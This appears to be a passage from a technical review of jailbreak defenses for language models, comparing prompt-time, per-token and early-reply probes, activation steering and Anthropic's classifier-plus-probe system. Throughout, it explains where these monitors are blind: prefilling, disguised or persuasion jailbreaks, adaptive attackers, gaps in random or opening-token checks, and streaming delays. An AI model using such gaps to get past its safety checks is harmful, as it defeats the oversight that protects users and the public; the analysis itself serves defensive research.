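| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |

PIGuard has by far the lowest attack success, but it also prevents the agent from completing over 40% of the tasks it could otherwise do. PromptGuard-2 did hardly better than no defense when Russinovich used an attacker that kept rewriting its inputs against each defense, although it seems to offer a useful reduction without this loss of completed tasks when the attacker doesn't adapt. CounterSteer, his own method, held the adaptive attacker to a 17.5% success rate, compared with 67.3% without a defense.

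## Should the check run on the prompt or during the reply?

A defense can check the prompt once, every token of the reply, or only the reply's first few tokens. If it computes the harm score only once, before the model replies, a disguised request has to look harmless only at that moment. In tests by Chua and colleagues, once the model had begun to answer a successful rewriting jailbreak, its activations resembled those of ordinary harmful replies, so a check during the reply might catch a request that the prompt check missed.

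### One check on the prompt

The CAST paper doesn't specify when the check runs or how often. Lee and colleagues write that either the prompt or the generated text can meet the condition, and that the code then adds the refusal vector at every later step. Kasliwal and colleagues, who used the official code for their 2026 re-test, checked only while the model processed the prompt. They did this to save computation and describe it as consistent with the original implementation. Bosco and Srinivasan's gate also decides once per prompt.

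A prompt check can act before the user sees any text. It also makes only one decision per request, so a false-positive rate measured on harmless prompts applies directly to similar user requests.

Saving computation is a weaker reason if the trigger is a linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

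Google also uses prompt checks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in its public Gemini models. A single check still has to combine the scores of many tokens, which is difficult in long prompts. Averaging all the scores can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, while one common weighting scheme fired too often on long harmless text. The probe they selected averages the scores within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they leave probes on replies to future work.

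### A check at every token

Harmful text can appear anywhere in a reply, which is the reason to check every token. But each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each token of a harmless reply sets off the trigger with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T

| False alarms per token | 5 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
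|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores, so in practice false alarms cluster and affect fewer replies than the figures in the table. Still, a per-token rate that looks negligible can cause false alarms in a large share of long replies.

A false alarm during the reply does more damage if the steering stays on. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, a false alarm at token 40 of a 500-token answer would add the refusal vector for the remaining 460 tokens, so one misclassified word could turn the rest of the answer into a refusal.

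DSAS avoids this rule by giving each token its own steering strength, but brief steering can still have lasting effects. An apology written under steering makes further refusal more likely. Attention also uses stored results from earlier tokens, which still contain the effect of the refusal vector. If the steered words mention crime or danger, they might raise the harm score and restart the steering. This feedback is plausible given the design but has not been measured.

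Cunningham and colleagues reduce false alarms by averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, they replace this with a running average that favors recent tokens. Suppose the threshold is zero and we take a simple average over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4 and the probe doesn't fire. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1 and it does.

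Training such a probe is harder than training one for prompts, because the labels describe whole exchanges (a prompt and its reply). A harmful reply may open with the same harmless sentence as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm throughout that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by its smoothed score z:

weight of token t = e^(z_t) / sum of e^z over all tokens

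A token that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful reply as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply. Smoothing and weighting each reduced attack success, and combining them reduced it most.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes relying on the highest-scoring token give false alarms over isolated words. The paper's probe requires evidence from several segments, which improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong baselines. Under any such requirement, a short harmful passage may not contain enough evidence to be detected.

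### Only the first tokens of the reply

After a few tokens, the model has often started either to answer or to refuse, and the user has seen very little. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes checking at this point with a linear probe on the average activation of the first five tokens. If the probe fires, the software stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. Averaging the tokens into one score also avoids the repeated chances of a false alarm that come from scoring each token separately.

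However, the opening of a reply can be misleading. Some steered replies in Bosco and Srinivasan's roleplay test began with a disclaimer and then complied. An attacker who knows that the probe reads only the first five tokens just needs those tokens to look harmless.

Indirect evidence suggests that a check works best close to the harmful text. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeProbing, which uses the model's word probabilities instead of its activations. At a random 20% of the reply's tokens, it measures how likely a fine-tuned copy of the model is to describe the text so far as illegal and unethical. The signal was strongest just after harmful text appeared and much weaker when the check came later. A check limited to the reply's opening would miss this signal if the harmful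 text came later.

Across seven published jailbreak methods, SafeProbing raised the share of failed attacks from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral 7B. These attacks weren't adapted to the defense. SafeProbing also checks at random points, so a harmful passage of ten tokens has about an 11% chance of containing no check.

### Mitra's argument about benign references

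Some defenses compare an activation with a benign reference, such as a direction or region typical of harmless prompts, and intervene only if the activation doesn't fit. Mitra also argues that any such defense that reads a single layer is "structurally blind" to attacks whose activations fit the reference, however often it checks.

If R is the set of activations that keep the trigger off, then an activation in R keeps it off almost by definition. The same is true of a trigger that reads ten layers, except that the input's combined score must be in the harmless range. It is also true of any text filter, which misses harmful text that it classifies as harmless.

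CAST and AlphaSteer don't quite match Mitra's description, because CAST's condition vector comes from both harmful and harmless prompts and AlphaSteer normally works at several layers. But the conditional still applies to both if "inside the reference" means "wherever the defense steers little or not at all".

The argument also applies to Mitra's own probe, which likewise applies a threshold to activations from one layer and so misses replies whose activations fall on the harmless side. The argument's contrapositive is only that an input the trigger catches must lie outside the reference. It doesn't imply that a probe on the reply will catch anything, although Mitra presents the probe as the argument's "constructive contrapositive". Moving the check to the reply helps only if it is harder to keep activations looking harmless while the model writes a harmful answer than while it reads the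 request. This is plausible, but only experiments can establish it.

### What remains after the withdrawal

Mitra's experiments were supposed to provide that evidence. They mainly tested prefilling, in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In a November 2026 note added to the paper's second version, Mitra says that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including those on prefilling and the reply-time probe. Mitra adds that the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments.

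That is correct for the conditional, but not for the paper's proof sketch. The sketch relies on the experiments for its claim that prefilling produces activations the trigger misclassifies as harmless, and concludes from this that the defense won't intervene. Without the experiments, that claim is unsupported. The paper's conclusion still includes the statement that these defenses can't detect prefilling, which is also unsupported without the experiments.

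Better data wouldn't fix the whole sketch, which allows AlphaSteer to fail in two ways. The activation can move into the benign region, or it can move out of the region and get a badly aimed correction. In the second case the defense has intervened, so the failure is in the steering rather than in a trigger that stayed off.

Prefilling the opening words of a reply can't change Latent Guard's score, because Latent Guard computes it from the activation at the user's last token, which comes before those words. Triggers that read the final token before the model starts writing, or that average over the prefilled words, could still be vulnerable.

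Other work has shown that some harmful requests evade a trigger and still get answers. Persuasion jailbreaks evaded Latent Guard in this way, and some of Derya and Sunar's inputs did the same with JBShield. The published attack success rates for AlphaSteer don't show whether the successful attacks had low scores or overcame the steering.

### Evidence from probes that read replies

The strongest evidence for reply-time probes comes from a system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic to defend against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It blocks replies instead of steering them, so it is closer to detect-then-refuse than to gated steering.

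An older version used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the reply. Some harmful replies looked harmless without the prompt, so the researchers switched to a single classifier that reads both. People trying to break the older system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, compared with 2 in 226,000 for the new one. The change makes sense, but these counts are weak evidence for it. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. Both systems also checked replies, so the comparison doesn't show what a reply check adds to a prompt check.

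The final system adds a probe:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

In a month-long background trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, but the full system flagged only 0.05%, or about one flag for every 110 probe alarms. The researchers could use a sensitive threshold because a probe alarm only led to a second check. A gated defense that steered after every such alarm would intervene in about one exchange in 18.

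A stricter threshold makes a probe more useful on its own. With the threshold set for a 0.1% refusal rate on a public collection of chats, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 held attack success to about 1.4% on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Because the attempts were recorded beforehand, nobody could adapt them to the probe.

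People who could adapt their attacks made about 198,000 attempts on the full system over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that did so for all eight. This is good evidence that the combined system resists attackers who learn by submitting queries, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributed or how the system would fare against an attacker who can read the probe's parameters. Experts outside the bounty program had also used substantial effort and automated tools to find attacks that worked across the questions on an earlier two-stage version without a probe.

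### What can a check stop once text has appeared?

The 1.4% figure counts an attack as stopped if the probe fires at any point in the reply, even near the end. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate attack success. A user who watches the reply appear word by word keeps everything shown before the probe fires.

Methods that wait for more evidence let more text through. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a separate monitor that stops a reply after a set number of harmful tokens, so a service that shows text immediately may already have displayed most of them. Averaging scores over recent tokens causes a similar delay. If tokens score −2 before the harmful text starts and 4 afterward, a 16-token average first rises above zero at the sixth harmful token.

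A service can hide those six tokens by displaying text 16 tokens late. It could also check the whole reply after the model finishes, but then users would wait much longer to see anything.

Without such a delay, a reply check works better against long answers than short ones. Stopping a long set of instructions after two sentences may prevent most of the harm, but a name or a number could appear before the check triggers. A prompt check can block either kind of answer if it recognizes the request. Anthropic's combined classifier first scores the prompt alone, then keeps checking as the reply grows.

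Steering is probably a poor response when the check triggers late in the reply, because the model keeps writing with its own harmful text still in the context, whereas a fixed refusal ends the reply. Zhao and colleagues observed in their work on SafeProbing that jailbroken models sometimes add a safety warning after giving a harmful answer. Steering toward refusal late in the reply might produce the same result. Mitra compared stopping the reply with steering it, but those results were also withdrawn.
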